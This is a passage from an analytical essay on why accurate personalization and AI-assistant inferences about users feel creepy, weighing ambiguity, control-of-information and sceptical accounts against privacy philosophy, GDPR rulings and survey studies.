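Participants rated recommendations with an unclear cause the creepiest for every topic, and exact matches came close only for health. But unlike the others, the recommendations with an unclear cause followed something like a private conversation. Some participants may have been puzzled, while others may have felt sure that their phone was listening. Both groups would give high ratings, but only the ratings from puzzled participants would support the ambiguity account. A better test would include a recommendation that was hard to explain but unrelated to anyone's conversations.

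The participants also rated how a creepy recommendation would change their attitudes, on scales where 3 meant no change. Their wish for transparency increased (4.11), as did their wish for control (3.99), but their willingness to buy an item that was exactly what they needed hardly changed (3.09). In a conference poster, Torkamaan and colleagues conclude that transparency and control can help to reduce creepiness. The participants wanted both, but the study didn't test whether providing them would work.

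Wayne Hoyer, a marketing professor at the University of Texas at Austin, and three colleagues at Bern, including Petrova, have since distinguished confusion from the suspicion of being watched. According to McCombs School of Business' *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers*, their paper in *Psychology & Marketing* describes a reaction in two stages. A consumer first finds an ad ambiguous and wonders what is behind it, then considers whether it is intrusive surveillance and feels uneasy if she decides it is.

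The researchers ran three studies with 1,800 participants. Some saw targeted ads for headphones or sneakers, for example shortly after talking about the product, while control groups saw untargeted ads. The personalized ads nearly doubled the feeling of being under surveillance. Perceptions of ambiguity and surveillance together explained 75% of the reported discomfort. This is a statistical association, and the combined figure doesn't show how much came from ambiguity. If most came from surveillance, the result would favour a different account.

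According to Petrova's thesis, which contains an earlier version of this work, the unease then activates reactance, the urge to resist, which makes people less willing to buy. In the published studies, each additional point of reactance reduced willingness to buy by about half a point on a 7-point scale. An additional point of creepiness may not have the same effect.

Petrova also found that reactance did more damage among people who had trusted the brand more. This fits poorly with Burgoon's theory that well-regarded people can more safely violate expectations. Perhaps customers expected better of a brand they trusted. As Kim and colleagues' Facebook study suggested, trust may help a company when people accept what it does, but hurt it when they don't.

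Hoyer thinks personalization may seem less creepy as consumers get used to it. This would make sense if unfamiliarity causes the creepiness, but a decline wouldn't show that people had come to approve of personalization, because they might only have stopped being surprised by it.

### People who understand and still object

If the trouble is that people can't tell how a system knew, a user who can tell should mind less. Langer and König argue this about ads for baby products: if the advertisers said where they got their information, the ads would be less ambiguous, more predictable and so less creepy. Under contextual integrity, however, an explanation will help only if it describes a flow of information people accept.

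Some evidence from chatbots fits the ambiguity account. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked to a chatbot over several sessions, and those whose chatbot had a memory rated it no creepier than the control group did. They could presumably guess where its knowledge came from, since they had supplied it. But contextual integrity would predict the same result, because the information stayed between the user and the chatbot.

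Ads that seem to draw on overheard conversations provide a harder test, although how often phones really eavesdrop is disputed. *Technically feasible, ethically questionable?* (Krause and Groeppel-Klein, 2025) reports seven experiments on such ads. In one, 83 people came to a laboratory, supposedly for a test of how fast they processed information. The experimenter first asked each person to help choose a cooling fan for the room, either by tapping a tablet or by answering aloud. An online newspaper then showed them an ad for the fan they had chosen. The two groups' average creepiness ratings were almost the same. But among those who had answered aloud, people who realized that the ad came from the conversation gave an average rating of 3.50 out of 7, compared with 2.02 for those who did not.

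So the people who had worked out how the ad came about were more uneasy than those who hadn't. This isn't decisive, because people who never connected the ad with the conversation had nothing to be puzzled about, and suspicious people may be both quicker to notice such things and quicker to dislike them. Another of the experiments avoids the second problem by randomly assigning participants to receive an explanation or not. All 480 participants read about someone who discusses a kitchen appliance in a café and later sees an ad for an oven. Some also saw an infographic explaining how phones listen to conversations and use them to select ads. Those who saw it found it easy to understand but rated the situation as creepier than the others did, and this went with a less favourable view of the ad and fewer clicks.

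A defender of the ambiguity account can reply that the infographic contained bad news, since without it the ad might have been a coincidence. Learning that the noise in the alley was an attacker wouldn't calm anyone either, so understanding should help only when the truth is harmless. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes that people are upset by what the system did. The account then needs another theory to explain why listening to a conversation is harmful when reading someone's clicks may not be.

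The defender can also reply that explaining how a system knew something doesn't explain what it will do next. A person who learns that her phone can hear her in a café may start to wonder what else it has heard and who else has the recordings. This reply could be right, and it can be tested. If the infographic reduced ambiguity about the ad but increased unease about the future, scores on the two halves of Langer and König's scale should have moved in opposite directions. Krause and Groeppel-Klein combined the halves into a single score, so their result can't show whether this happened.

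Assistants that let users read their saved memories offer a milder version of the same test. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a small study of people using ChatGPT to develop software, 17 of the 20 participants already knew that ChatGPT personalized its answers. Fourteen reviewed their memories when asked, and they still worried about privacy and whether some memories were appropriate to keep. Some would accept memories about a project but not about themselves, so they were distinguishing between kinds of information rather than asking for clarity. Even these users may not have understood everything, though. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that people have widely different ideas of how an assistant's memory works, and a list of saved facts doesn't show when the assistant will use them.

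The ambiguity account explains only part of the criticism of Samaritans Radar. Critics knew how the app picked out tweets, but they couldn't know which follower would receive an alert, or whether that person would offer help or start bullying. The account explains this worry well. It doesn't explain their complaint about consent, which would have stood even if they had known who would get each alert.

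Suppose the woman with the sick-leave note opens her user model and finds an entry saying she has a chronic illness. She sees which message it came from and learns that the assistant will take it into account whenever she asks about her career. She now knows how it knew and what it will do. By McAndrew and Koehnke's definition, she has no more reason to feel creeped out than the mugger's victim does, but she may still want the entry deleted.

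## Third account: the person loses control over what others know and do

According to the third account, the woman who wants to delete "chronic illness" from her user model objects because it was up to her to decide who learned about her health, and the assistant's inference took that decision away from her. She would object even if she had fully expected the inference. The account also covers the consequences, since anyone who knows that she is ill and overworked can influence her more easily.

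### Deciding who sees what

*Why Privacy Is Important* (1975), by the philosopher James Rachels, makes the classic argument that people can keep their relationships with friends, employers and doctors distinct only if they control who knows what about them. A banker may ask how much money a customer has, because their relationship entitles the banker to know, but the customer can tell a stranger who asks that it is none of his business.

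On this view, a request to edit a sick-leave note entitles the assistant only to the information it needs for the edit. But Munch argues in *Don't Look* (2021) that Rachels never properly explained how a relationship creates duties to respect privacy. Munch suggests that people who enter a relationship commit themselves to its norms, and that others fail to respect their choices if they ignore those commitments. This change brings Rachels's account close to contextual integrity, so it has the same difficulty with assistants, because nobody has settled what kind of relationship a user has with one.

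In *What Is the Right to Privacy?* (2015), Andrei Marmor argues that people have an interest in showing different sides of themselves to different people, and that the right to privacy protects reasonable control over this. He adds in the abstract, reprinted in *Marmor on Privacy* (2014), that people need a reasonably secure and predictable environment for the flow of information. Someone violates the right by manipulating that environment in a way that unjustifiably reduces other people's control. Marmor asks only for "reasonable" control because, as Rumbold and Wilson explain in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2018), nobody can fully determine how others see them and nobody should have too much say in it. For example, the tax authorities should know about a bank account in the Cayman Islands even if its owner objects.

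Marmor thinks a violation mostly depends on how someone obtained information, and the woman typed her messages freely, so his account doesn't obviously condemn inference. But his point about the environment offers a way to criticize it. When she wrote that she had a fever "again", she could predict what an ordinary reader would make of the word. A system that can combine it with two years of other conversations can infer far more. She can no longer present herself as a healthy person with a passing fever, because she can't tell which of her words will reveal otherwise.

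A company could reply that telling her what its system can do is enough to make the environment predictable again. That would address the second account better than this one. If she has to stop mentioning her health to keep her illness to herself, she still loses control, though in a different way.

Susser (2016), in *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship*, objects to defining privacy as control over information. Besides concealing and revealing facts, people try to shape how others interpret those facts. The woman may have offered to send the client handoff that evening to show that she was conscientious, while the assistant took the offer as a sign that she was under pressure. Even if both readings are correct, she may mind that the assistant settled on its own reading before she could give hers.

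The communication scholar Sandra Petronio arrived at similar ideas by studying how people disclose private information. According to her theory of communication privacy management, people believe they own this information. When they confide in someone, that person becomes a co-owner, and the two work out who else may know, often without discussing it. Petronio calls it "boundary turbulence" when this arrangement fails, for example because a confidant repeats a secret or never realized it was one.

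This explains how the woman could be content to let the assistant remember her fever and still expect a say in where that information goes. The chronic illness is a harder case because she never confided it, so she never made anyone a co-owner. The company could say that it produced the conclusion itself and owes her nothing for it. Petronio's theory predicts that she will feel the information is hers, but that feeling doesn't establish that she has a right to it.

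### Can a correct conclusion violate a right?

When Samaritans launched Radar, it told the public that privacy was not an issue because the app analysed only public tweets. Rumbold and Wilson, philosophers at University College London, find the same reasoning in Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Right to Privacy* (1975). Thomson imagines someone who owns a picture and has a right that others not look at it. The owner waives the right by inviting people to look, but also by absent-mindedly leaving the picture where visitors would have trouble not seeing it. In another of her examples, a couple shout at each other with the windows open, and a passer-by who stops to listen behaves badly but does not violate their rights. Thomson also denies that anyone can violate a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him."

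Thomson also argues, in a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy*, that acquaintances who share very personal gossip violate no right if they learned the facts fairly and broke no confidence. According to Pomona College's lecture notes, she reasons that the right to privacy is just a collection of other rights, such as rights over one's property and one's person. Someone who thinks about facts he was freely given doesn't take or touch anything, so it is hard to see which of these rights he could violate. Thomson did not discuss inference explicitly, but Rumbold and Wilson think her reasoning covers it.

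They reject that conclusion. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A person waives a right only by doing so intentionally.
2. Someone who intentionally discloses one fact may not intend to disclose another that follows from it.
3. She therefore hasn't waived her right to privacy over the second fact.
4. That right gives others a duty not to obtain or spread information that they have reason to think she wants to keep private, and working it out is one way of obtaining it.

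Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. To promote genetic research, she posts her DNA online under her own name, without realizing that a specialist could detect the disorder from it. A researcher named Brian detects it and tells the newspapers. In their view, he violates her right to privacy even though she published the data herself.

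One reply is that Annabel should have known better. Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, considers whether people like her might lose their right to privacy through carelessness, even if they never waived it. Rumbold and Wilson answer that carelessness doesn't forfeit the right, just as a driver who leaves the keys in the car still owns the car.

Brian also told the newspapers, and most people would probably condemn him for that alone, so the example is weaker evidence about inference than it appears. Rumbold and Wilson separate inference from disclosure in another case, in which Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and he deduces the disorder from her stories. They accept that he infringes her right by making any effort to work it out, even if he never tells anyone, though they admit that this conclusion is surprising.

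They accept, however, that people have no duty to avoid inferences they can't help making. If a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef and then serves a terrible coq au vin, his guests will inevitably draw a conclusion. They also accept that an infringement can be justified. Someone who works out that his sister has lost her job may be right to tell the family so that they can support her.

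Finally, people have to avoid only inferences they have reason to think are unwelcome. Rumbold and Wilson consider it acceptable to detect flu from tweets, because flu carries no stigma and the writers were openly describing their symptoms. (They disclose that they advised a project that did this.) They consider detecting suicidal thoughts from tweets a violation. By the same standard, an assistant could infer from the sick-leave note that the woman is ill this week, but not that she has a chronic illness, which many people would want to keep private.

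Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view with the "Inference Principle", which holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys, and concludes that Smith does too. Smith doesn't realize this follows and doesn't want Tom to know. But Tom learned both facts legitimately and reasoned correctly, so Mainz finds it hard to see what Tom did wrong.

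In another of Mainz's examples, a data scientist named Tim trains a model on public data and discovers that owners of a certain pickup truck tend to vote Republican. His neighbour Jones has often bored him with details of such a truck, so Tim uses the model to predict how Jones is likely to vote. Mainz thinks Tim violates no right, even though Jones wanted to keep his politics private.

Mainz then disputes the first step of Rumbold and Wilson's argument. If consent is a form of communication, people can sometimes waive a right by accident, because what they communicate may differ from what they intend. Mainz also thinks a duty not to infer would have absurd results. If Tim already knew about the trucks and knew he couldn't stop himself from applying the correlation, he would have some duty to look away when Jones drove home and to cover his ears when Jones started talking about his new truck.

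This is a good objection to imposing such a duty on neighbours, but it has much less force against a company, which chooses whether to build a process that searches old conversations for lasting facts about people. Mainz's appeal to legitimate steps is also less decisive than it looks, because Rumbold and Wilson can agree that all the earlier steps were legitimate and still deny that the inference itself is.

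Two of Mainz's concessions probably matter more for assistants than this dispute does. The first is that the Inference Principle permits people to make inferences, but not to use them in every way. The second is that if Tom had asked Smith for the facts because he knew what they would reveal, and Smith did not know, Tom may have obtained them by deception. Mainz suggests that the principle would not protect Tom in that case. A company that encourages people to chat freely, while knowing much better than they do what it can infer, is at least close to this situation.

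### Inference as a form of snooping

Munch reaches a conclusion similar to Rumbold and Wilson's with a different argument. Many people agree that X-raying someone's safe violates their privacy. Suppose a data scientist could instead predict the safe's contents about as reliably from ordinary facts about its owner. Munch argues that the most influential explanations of why the X-ray is wrong also apply to some predictions. For example, if the X-ray is wrong because someone could misuse the information, a good prediction creates the same danger.

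A prediction of this kind can show only that the woman is probably ill, because it rests on the facts that most people with a certain pattern of messages are chronically ill and that her messages fit the pattern. Munch thinks people can have a privacy interest in how confident others are of something about them, even when the others don't outright believe it. This seems right, since an insurer could turn the woman down because she is probably ill.

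The argument is weaker if what makes the X-ray wrong is how it obtains the information. Thomson would say the X-ray intrudes on the owner's property, which the prediction doesn't do. Mainz similarly thinks the prediction is acceptable if the data behind it were legitimately obtained. So Munch's comparison will persuade people who already think privacy protects them from what others might learn, but is less likely to persuade those who think it protects them from certain ways of learning it.

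In a later paper, *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, Munch asks how someone can violate the right to privacy without learning anything. In one example, a man hides a camera in someone's house but never watches the footage. In another, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that all the beliefs she forms about Linda are false. Both seem to violate the right. Munch argues that every such violation is an inquiry, or at least a step that could form part of one, and that an inquiry can include drawing inferences as well as gathering evidence.

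This is only a necessary condition, so it doesn't show that any particular inference violates a right. But it suggests why an inference's accuracy could be irrelevant. Shoshana wrongs Linda by going through her diary, whether or not she understands what she reads. The condition also helps distinguish a developer who lets an assistant notice an illness while it edits a note, which is a little like overhearing something, from one who runs a process to find out which users are ill, which is much more like an investigation.

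Some philosophers think holding a belief can be morally wrong in itself. Munch argues that privacy may sometimes require people to suspend judgment about others, although this depends on disputed claims about how far people control their beliefs. In *Analogous Wrongs*, Schneider (2024) compares privacy violations to direct discrimination and proposes that knowing something about another person can be wrongful if the knowledge relies on illicit reasons for belief. The woman's user model is a record that a company chose to create and keep, so she can object to it without claiming a right over anyone's private thoughts.

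### Knowledge that gives power

Marmor doesn't count the fear of misuse as a privacy concern, strictly speaking. He agrees that the law protects medical records largely because an employer who learns that someone has cancer may decline to promote her, but he regards avoiding such treatment as a separate interest. Munch replies that obtaining information about someone can violate her privacy partly because it exposes her to the risk of misuse, even if nobody misuses the information.

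A person is easier to steer when others know her weaknesses. Someone who knows that she is exhausted, lonely or short of money can guess which offers she will accept and when to make them. An assistant that adjusts its career advice because of a user's illness without telling her is also steering her, even if nothing is being sold and the change is meant to help her.

This part of the account is less controversial than the claim that inference alone violates a right. Mainz argues that Facebook doesn't violate people's right to privacy by inferring their politics from their friends, but allows that it might wrong them by using the result to target manipulative political ads. But plenty of good advice also depends on knowing someone's weaknesses. A nurse who knows a patient is afraid of needles may distract him before an injection, and he will probably be grateful. So a critic has to explain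 why a particular use of the knowledge is objectionable, for instance because it works only if the person doesn't notice it, or because it serves the company's aims and works against the person's own.

Philosophers also disagree about whether merely having this power wrongs her. According to Munch, the philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the right to privacy protects people against anyone who gets into a position to invade their privacy and intends to do so, now or later. Munch prefers Thomson's view that a neighbour who invents an X-ray device violates no right until he points it at the house. But the company that stores a record of the woman's illness has already looked, and is only refraining from influencing her. Even if having that power violates no right while it goes unused, she may reasonably dislike depending on the company's restraint.

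People who feel pressured often resist, a response called reactance. *Getting Too Personal* (White, Zahay, Thorbjørnsen and Shavitt, 2008) reports two experiments on reactance to highly personalized marketing emails. Recipients resisted the emails and responded less favourably to the offer when the sender didn't explicitly justify the fit between the offer and their personal characteristics. A good justification removed this effect. The effect appeared mainly among people who saw little use in the service, so the justification mattered less to those who thought it useful.

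These results fit the idea that people resist personalization when it feels like pressure. They fit less well with the claim that people are defending a right to control their information. The justification removed the resistance even though it didn't let recipients withdraw any information or limit what the sender could do with it. A useful service also wouldn't undo a violation of their rights, although people may be more willing to overlook a wrong that benefits them. The justification may also have worked by making the email less puzzling, as the second account would predict. Reactance is therefore better evidence of how a message feels than of whether the sender was entitled to the information behind it.

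### What European law does about inferences

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which can include other people's opinions about them. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data. But in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that the law protects inferences much less than it protects the data people provide. In their view, people have weaker rights to know about inferred data, correct it, delete it or object to its use.

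They proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation and that are hard to verify, when companies use them for important decisions. A company would have to justify such an inference in advance by explaining:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
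- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could also challenge the inference afterwards. Only the last of these requirements is about accuracy. A bank that could reliably infer pregnancy from shopping records would still have to explain why it should consider pregnancy when deciding on a loan.

Mainz, by contrast, argues that legislators who want the law to reflect morality should probably not extend data protection to inferences from legitimately obtained information. But this doesn't follow from the Inference Principle alone. A government can regulate an activity because it is dangerous, without showing that everyone who does it violates somebody's rights. American officials proposed regulating large purchases of ammonium nitrate on these grounds.

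The Court of Justice has extended the GDPR's strongest protection to some data that are sensitive only because of what they reveal. The GDPR prohibits companies and public bodies from processing sensitive data, including data about health, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their spouses or partners. A partner's name may reveal a person's sexual orientation, and in August 2022 the Court ruled that publishing information that could indirectly disclose it counts as processing sensitive data.

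Later rulings develop this approach. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court applied the prohibition to data about visits to websites and apps that relate to sensitive subjects. It held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In October 2024, it ruled in the *Lindenapotheke* case that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer might be buying it for someone else.

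The other ruling from October 2024 comes closest to the dispute between Thomson and her critics. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation during a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not authorize Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, obtained outside its platform, to personalize his ads. The Court was interpreting a statute, but its answer resembles Rumbold and Wilson's view that someone who makes one thing public doesn't give up protection for everything related to it.

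These rulings, if applied broadly, could cover many chat histories, because most long ones contain something from which a model could infer a user's health or politics. The list of sensitive data also leaves gaps. The assistant's note that the woman has a chronic illness is health data, but a note that she gives in whenever her manager insists may get only the GDPR's ordinary protection, although it would be more useful to anyone who wanted to influence her.

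## Fourth account: discomfort is a poor guide to wrongdoing

The first three accounts differ on what is wrong with an accurate inference, but all rest on the assumption that people's unease is a sign of some wrong. Sceptics reject that assumption. They think the woman who finds "chronic illness" in her user model may feel uneasy just because she isn't used to software that draws conclusions about her. More accurate inferences won't remove that unease, but it will probably fade as she gets used to the software.

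### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can still condemn a mailer that reveals a teenager's pregnancy to her father, or an employer who refuses someone a promotion because of an inferred illness, since both can do serious harm. She denies only that feeling creepy makes a practice wrong.

Discomfort is a poor guide to wrongdoing partly because people react differently to the same practice, as Reitinger and colleagues found with their charts of web tracking. A rule against creepy inferences would have to specify whose reactions count. Reactions also depend on things that have little to do with harm, such as the time of day when Langer and König's experimenters approached people with a questionnaire. Irina Shklovski, who studies creepy apps, told the University of Copenhagen (2022) that users may feel discomfort even when "objectively everything is fine", for instance when a safeguard already prevents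 misuse of their data.

People are also uneasy about the wrong things. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that gave a nationally representative sample of 2,014 American internet users 17 true-or-false statements about data practices. 44% agreed that some social media platforms listen to conversations through smartphones to choose ads, which the researchers count as false, and another 40% didn't know. 63% didn't know that an online store may legally charge people different prices depending on where they are. Someone who trusts her feelings may therefore worry about her phone's microphone and not notice that a store is charging her more because of her location.

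Unease often doesn't seem to change behavior, either. People who object to tracking still carry loyalty cards and use free email, and researchers call this gap between stated concern and conduct the privacy paradox. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper cite a 2015 survey by the consultancy Accenture in which 60% of shoppers wanted real-time promotions, but only 20% wanted retailers to know their location. Marketers conclude from such results that people willingly exchange data for benefits, despite the concerns they report in surveys.

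Finally, a rule based on unease would take help away from people who want it. Someone who is tired of explaining her chronic illness in every conversation may be delighted when an assistant plans a route with few hills without being told why she needs one. She can't turn that inference back on if the developer forbids it because other users find it creepy, whereas those users could at least turn memory off if it were allowed.

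### Caller ID and Gmail

Sceptics can also point to technologies that alarmed people and then became ordinary. When American telephone companies introduced caller ID in the late 1980s, critics objected that it disclosed callers' numbers without their permission. It could, for example, help a violent husband find a wife who phoned him from a shelter. Today many people ignore calls that arrive without a number.

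But the service the critics had attacked also changed. In the 1990s, federal rules required telephone companies to let callers withhold their numbers free of charge by dialling a short code. The critics' unease had drawn attention to a real danger, which regulators then reduced.

Gmail is a less convincing example than it first appears. Google launched it in 2004 and scanned users' mail to choose the ads beside it. Privacy groups asked the company to suspend the service, but more than a billion people eventually used it, which shows that people will use an email service that scans their mail for ads. The scanning did not become a settled custom, however, since Google announced in 2017 that it would stop scanning mail to personalize ads.

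It is also unclear how much users knew about what they were accepting, and people can't get used to a practice they don't know about. According to Ranking Digital Rights (2016), Roxana Geambasu's team at Columbia University found evidence that an advertising tool used by Gmail until November 2014 targeted ads using sensitive personal information.

Telling people more might not have changed much, though. In an experiment described in the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, 1,441 Americans read either vague or explicit excerpts from policies on Google's email scanning and Facebook's facial recognition. *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?* (Strahilevitz and Kugler, 2016) reports that the two groups' answers did not differ, although many participants read the excerpts closely. The details may not bother people, or participants may have assumed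 that accepting any policy lets a company do as it likes.

If sceptics count only the technologies that survived, the alarm will always look mistaken. Samaritans Radar also caused alarm, but nobody got used to it because the charity closed it.

### Gut feelings and second thoughts

People can feel uneasy about something without worrying about it. Chanda Phelan, Cliff Lampe and Paul Resnick of the University of Michigan School of Information studied this by interviewing 37 undergraduates. According to UMSI's *Users feel both creeped out, unworried over online privacy* (2016), the researchers had earlier offered students course credit for installing a browser extension that logged their visits to social media and other websites. The interviews covered the extension and the students' wider views on privacy. The paper's title, "It's Creepy, But It Doesn't Bother Me", sums up what the students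 said.

Phelan and her colleagues distinguish intuitive concern, a gut feeling about an intrusion, from considered concern, which comes from weighing its risks and benefits. They think the privacy paradox can arise in two ways. A student may install the extension because it doesn't feel alarming, though she would object if she thought about it. Or she may feel alarmed, decide on reflection that the risk is small, and install it anyway. Some of the alarm may then remain and affect what she does later.

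The student who overrules her own alarm supports the sceptics, since she too has concluded that the feeling was a poor guide. But the student who never felt alarmed is a problem for them, because she felt no unease about something she would have rejected. If unease is an unreliable sign of wrongdoing, then a lack of unease is an unreliable sign that nothing is wrong, so a company can't defend an inference by pointing out that few users were upset.

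Considered judgments aren't always reliable either. The students' concern depended partly on how much risk they thought a new intrusion added, and they regarded government surveillance as inevitable and unlikely to affect them. Someone who believes that companies already know everything about her will see little risk in their learning one more thing. She may weigh that risk correctly and still wish they had never learned so much about her.

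The interviews with 37 students from one course show that these patterns exist, but can't show how common they are. Google also helped fund the study.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove rejects the paradox. Seberger, Shklovski and colleagues (2022), in *Still Creepy After All These Years*, summarize his objection that researchers measure what people do in specific situations but ask about their attitudes in general, and neither can be inferred from the other. A woman who accepts a loyalty card at one supermarket has not revealed how much she values privacy in general. By the same reasoning, her general dislike of tracking doesn't show that she objects to a particular assistant's memory. If Solove is right, both the sceptics and the critics who cite broad surveys of concern against them lose some of their evidence.

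### Staying because refusal seems pointless

People may also keep using a product because they think they have no real choice. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) use the term "digital resignation" for wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. The woman with the sick-leave note might keep using her assistant because her job now depends on it and she assumes any other would make the same inferences.

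Turow and his colleagues measured resignation in two national surveys, by telephone in early 2015 and mostly online in 2022. People counted as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had little of it. Both surveys also asked people to imagine that their usual supermarket offered them discounts in return for information about them.

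| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Want control over what marketers learn | 84% | 91% |
| Have little control | 65% | 79% |
| Resigned (agree with both) | 58% | 74% |
| Would take the supermarket's offer | 43% | 47% |
| Resigned, among those who would take it | 57% | 81% |

In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, Turow calls the rise from 58% to 74% large. Some of the rise may come from the change in method or a change in wording. In 2015 people agreed that they had "come to accept" having little control, while the 2022 results table uses "come to believe", which is a weaker claim.

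The 2015 results don't support Turow and colleagues' argument that people give up their data because they are resigned. People who would take the discount were no more likely to be resigned than anyone else, and the correlation between resignation and accepting various discounts was -0.01. Accepting them correlated much more strongly with thinking that such exchanges were fair (0.56), so a sceptic could fairly say that people who took the deal tended to like it.

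The 2022 results fit the argument better. If 81% of those who would take the offer were resigned, the figure for everyone else must have been about 68%. But the difference is modest and doesn't show that resignation caused anyone to accept. A person can want more control, know that she has little, and still think a discount is worth having.

Another result from 2015 is more damaging to the sceptics. Interviewers asked the people who accepted the discount whether they would still accept it if the supermarket used their purchases to make particular inferences. Acceptance fell from 43% of the whole sample to 33% if the store would infer whether they bought low-fat foods, 21% if it would infer the health of someone in the family, and 19% if it would infer whether they were going through a major life event, which would include pregnancy. More than half of those who had agreed to share their grocery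 records thus refused to allow either of the last two inferences. Naming an inference may itself have made people suspicious, and no real discount was at stake. Even so, a company can't assume that customers who accept data collection also accept whatever it infers.

In the 2015 survey, people who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned. In 2022, 84% of people with more than a bachelor's degree were resigned, compared with 70% of those with a high school education or less. So ignorance alone doesn't explain resignation, and teaching people how personalization works may not make them more content with it.

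Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Hargittai and Marwick (2016), in *What Can I Really Do?*, held focus groups with young adults and attributed the privacy paradox to what they call online apathy. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, argue that such feelings are shared, and that both institutions and individuals come to accept data accumulation as inevitable.

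### Discomfort that no longer deters

Seberger and colleagues offer a related explanation. They think people have come to regard discomfort as a normal part of using apps, so they put up with it. To study this, they asked 751 Americans to imagine using Remember Music, an invented app that identifies songs and shows personalized ads. Some participants read only this description. Others also read about one of three further incidents:

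- The app recommended songs that people nearby were playing, although the user hadn't known that it used her location.
- It put her listening history, including some graphic images, on her social media profile, where her family and coworkers could see it.
- It told her that an artist would be playing nearby, although she had only talked about the artist with her partner.

All three incidents made the app seem creepier, and the first two also made people less willing to keep using it. For each standard deviation of additional discomfort, willingness was 0.20 standard deviations lower for the location incident and 0.30 lower for the social media incident. This counts against the claim that unease changes nothing, although participants only said what they would do with an imaginary app.

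People found the version of the app with the artist recommendation creepier than the plain version but were about as willing to keep using it, and how uncomfortable they felt was not significantly related to their willingness. People who considered the app's use of data realistic were more willing to keep using it. Seberger and colleagues infer that people who expect apps to be creepy tend to use them anyway.

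This interpretation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because normalization happens over time and the researchers questioned each participant only once. Participants may also have kept the app because they couldn't tell whether it had listened to a conversation, and saw no reason to give it up over a suspicion.

The results distinguish getting used to a technology from continuing to use it despite unease, which sceptics tend to conflate. People who have got used to a technology no longer feel uneasy about it, as most people no longer do about caller ID. Seberger's participants still felt uneasy, but in the third case the feeling did not deter them. Their willingness to continue is therefore poor evidence that they had come to think the practice was fine.

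Even if the unease faded, that wouldn't show it had been mistaken. A tenant whose landlord lets himself in every week may eventually stop being startled, but the landlord still has no right to do it. *The Creeps as a Moral Emotion*, a philosophical article, argues that feeling creeped out can be an accurate response to wrongdoing, including very serious wrongdoing, though another emotion is sometimes more appropriate. Similarly, many people fear harmless spiders, but that doesn't mean fear is never a response to real danger. The sceptics are right that unease can't settle whether an inference is wrong, but it can be a good reason to investigate.

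### Telling acceptance from resignation

Turow and colleagues point out that people who are resigned to personalization and people who approve of it may behave identically. The simplest way for researchers to tell them apart is to let people refuse easily and without penalty. Those who approve would keep personalization, while those who are resigned to it would refuse. Researchers have to ask everyone directly, because if the setting is hidden in a menu, the results also depend on who has the patience to find it. And the rest of the product has to work equally well after a refusal.

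Apple has come close to running this test. Since 2021 it has required apps to ask before they track people across other companies' apps and websites, and refusing takes one tap. Analytics firms' counts vary widely, but they have generally found that more people refuse than agree. This suggests that many people who had tolerated such tracking did not approve of it. It is weaker evidence about assistants, because people can see how they benefit when an assistant remembers them, and the benefit of advertisers' tracking is much less obvious.

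Support for regulation is another clue, because people can favour a law without giving up any product. In the 2022 survey, 79% of Americans considered it urgent for Congress to regulate companies' use of personal information, which would be odd if most were content with current practice. However, the question was about how urgent regulation was, which may have encouraged respondents to assume it was needed.

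Monteiro and colleagues provide some evidence for the sceptics' view in the case of assistants. Their 18 participants, all regular ChatGPT users, rated inferences drawn from their own chats and reacted with more curiosity than distress. Even those who described themselves as very concerned about privacy were generally comfortable with the company behind the assistant making and using such inferences. Resignation doesn't easily explain this, since people resigned to the practice could still tell a researcher that it made them uncomfortable. But most participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and people willing to give researchers their chat histories are probably less worried than most.

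Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts, so people who leave it on may approve of it, be resigned to it, or never have thought about it. Developers could learn more by asking every new user to choose, with neither option preselected, and by asking a separate question about health inferences. They could then ask the same people every few months how uneasy they felt and whether they thought the assistant should be making such inferences at all. If both their unease and their objections faded, the sceptics' prediction would look right. If only the unease faded, people would have got used to something they still thought was wrong.

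## Does being right make it worse?

Accuracy is not enough to make personalization acceptable under any of the four accounts, but that leaves open whether people mind a correct inference more than a wrong one. Researchers have tested this by showing people what a system inferred about them and asking how they felt. One study of 200 people concluded that accuracy made reactions worse, and a later study of 465 people concluded that it made them better. The two studies measured different things, which explains some of the conflict.

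### Studies that seem to disagree

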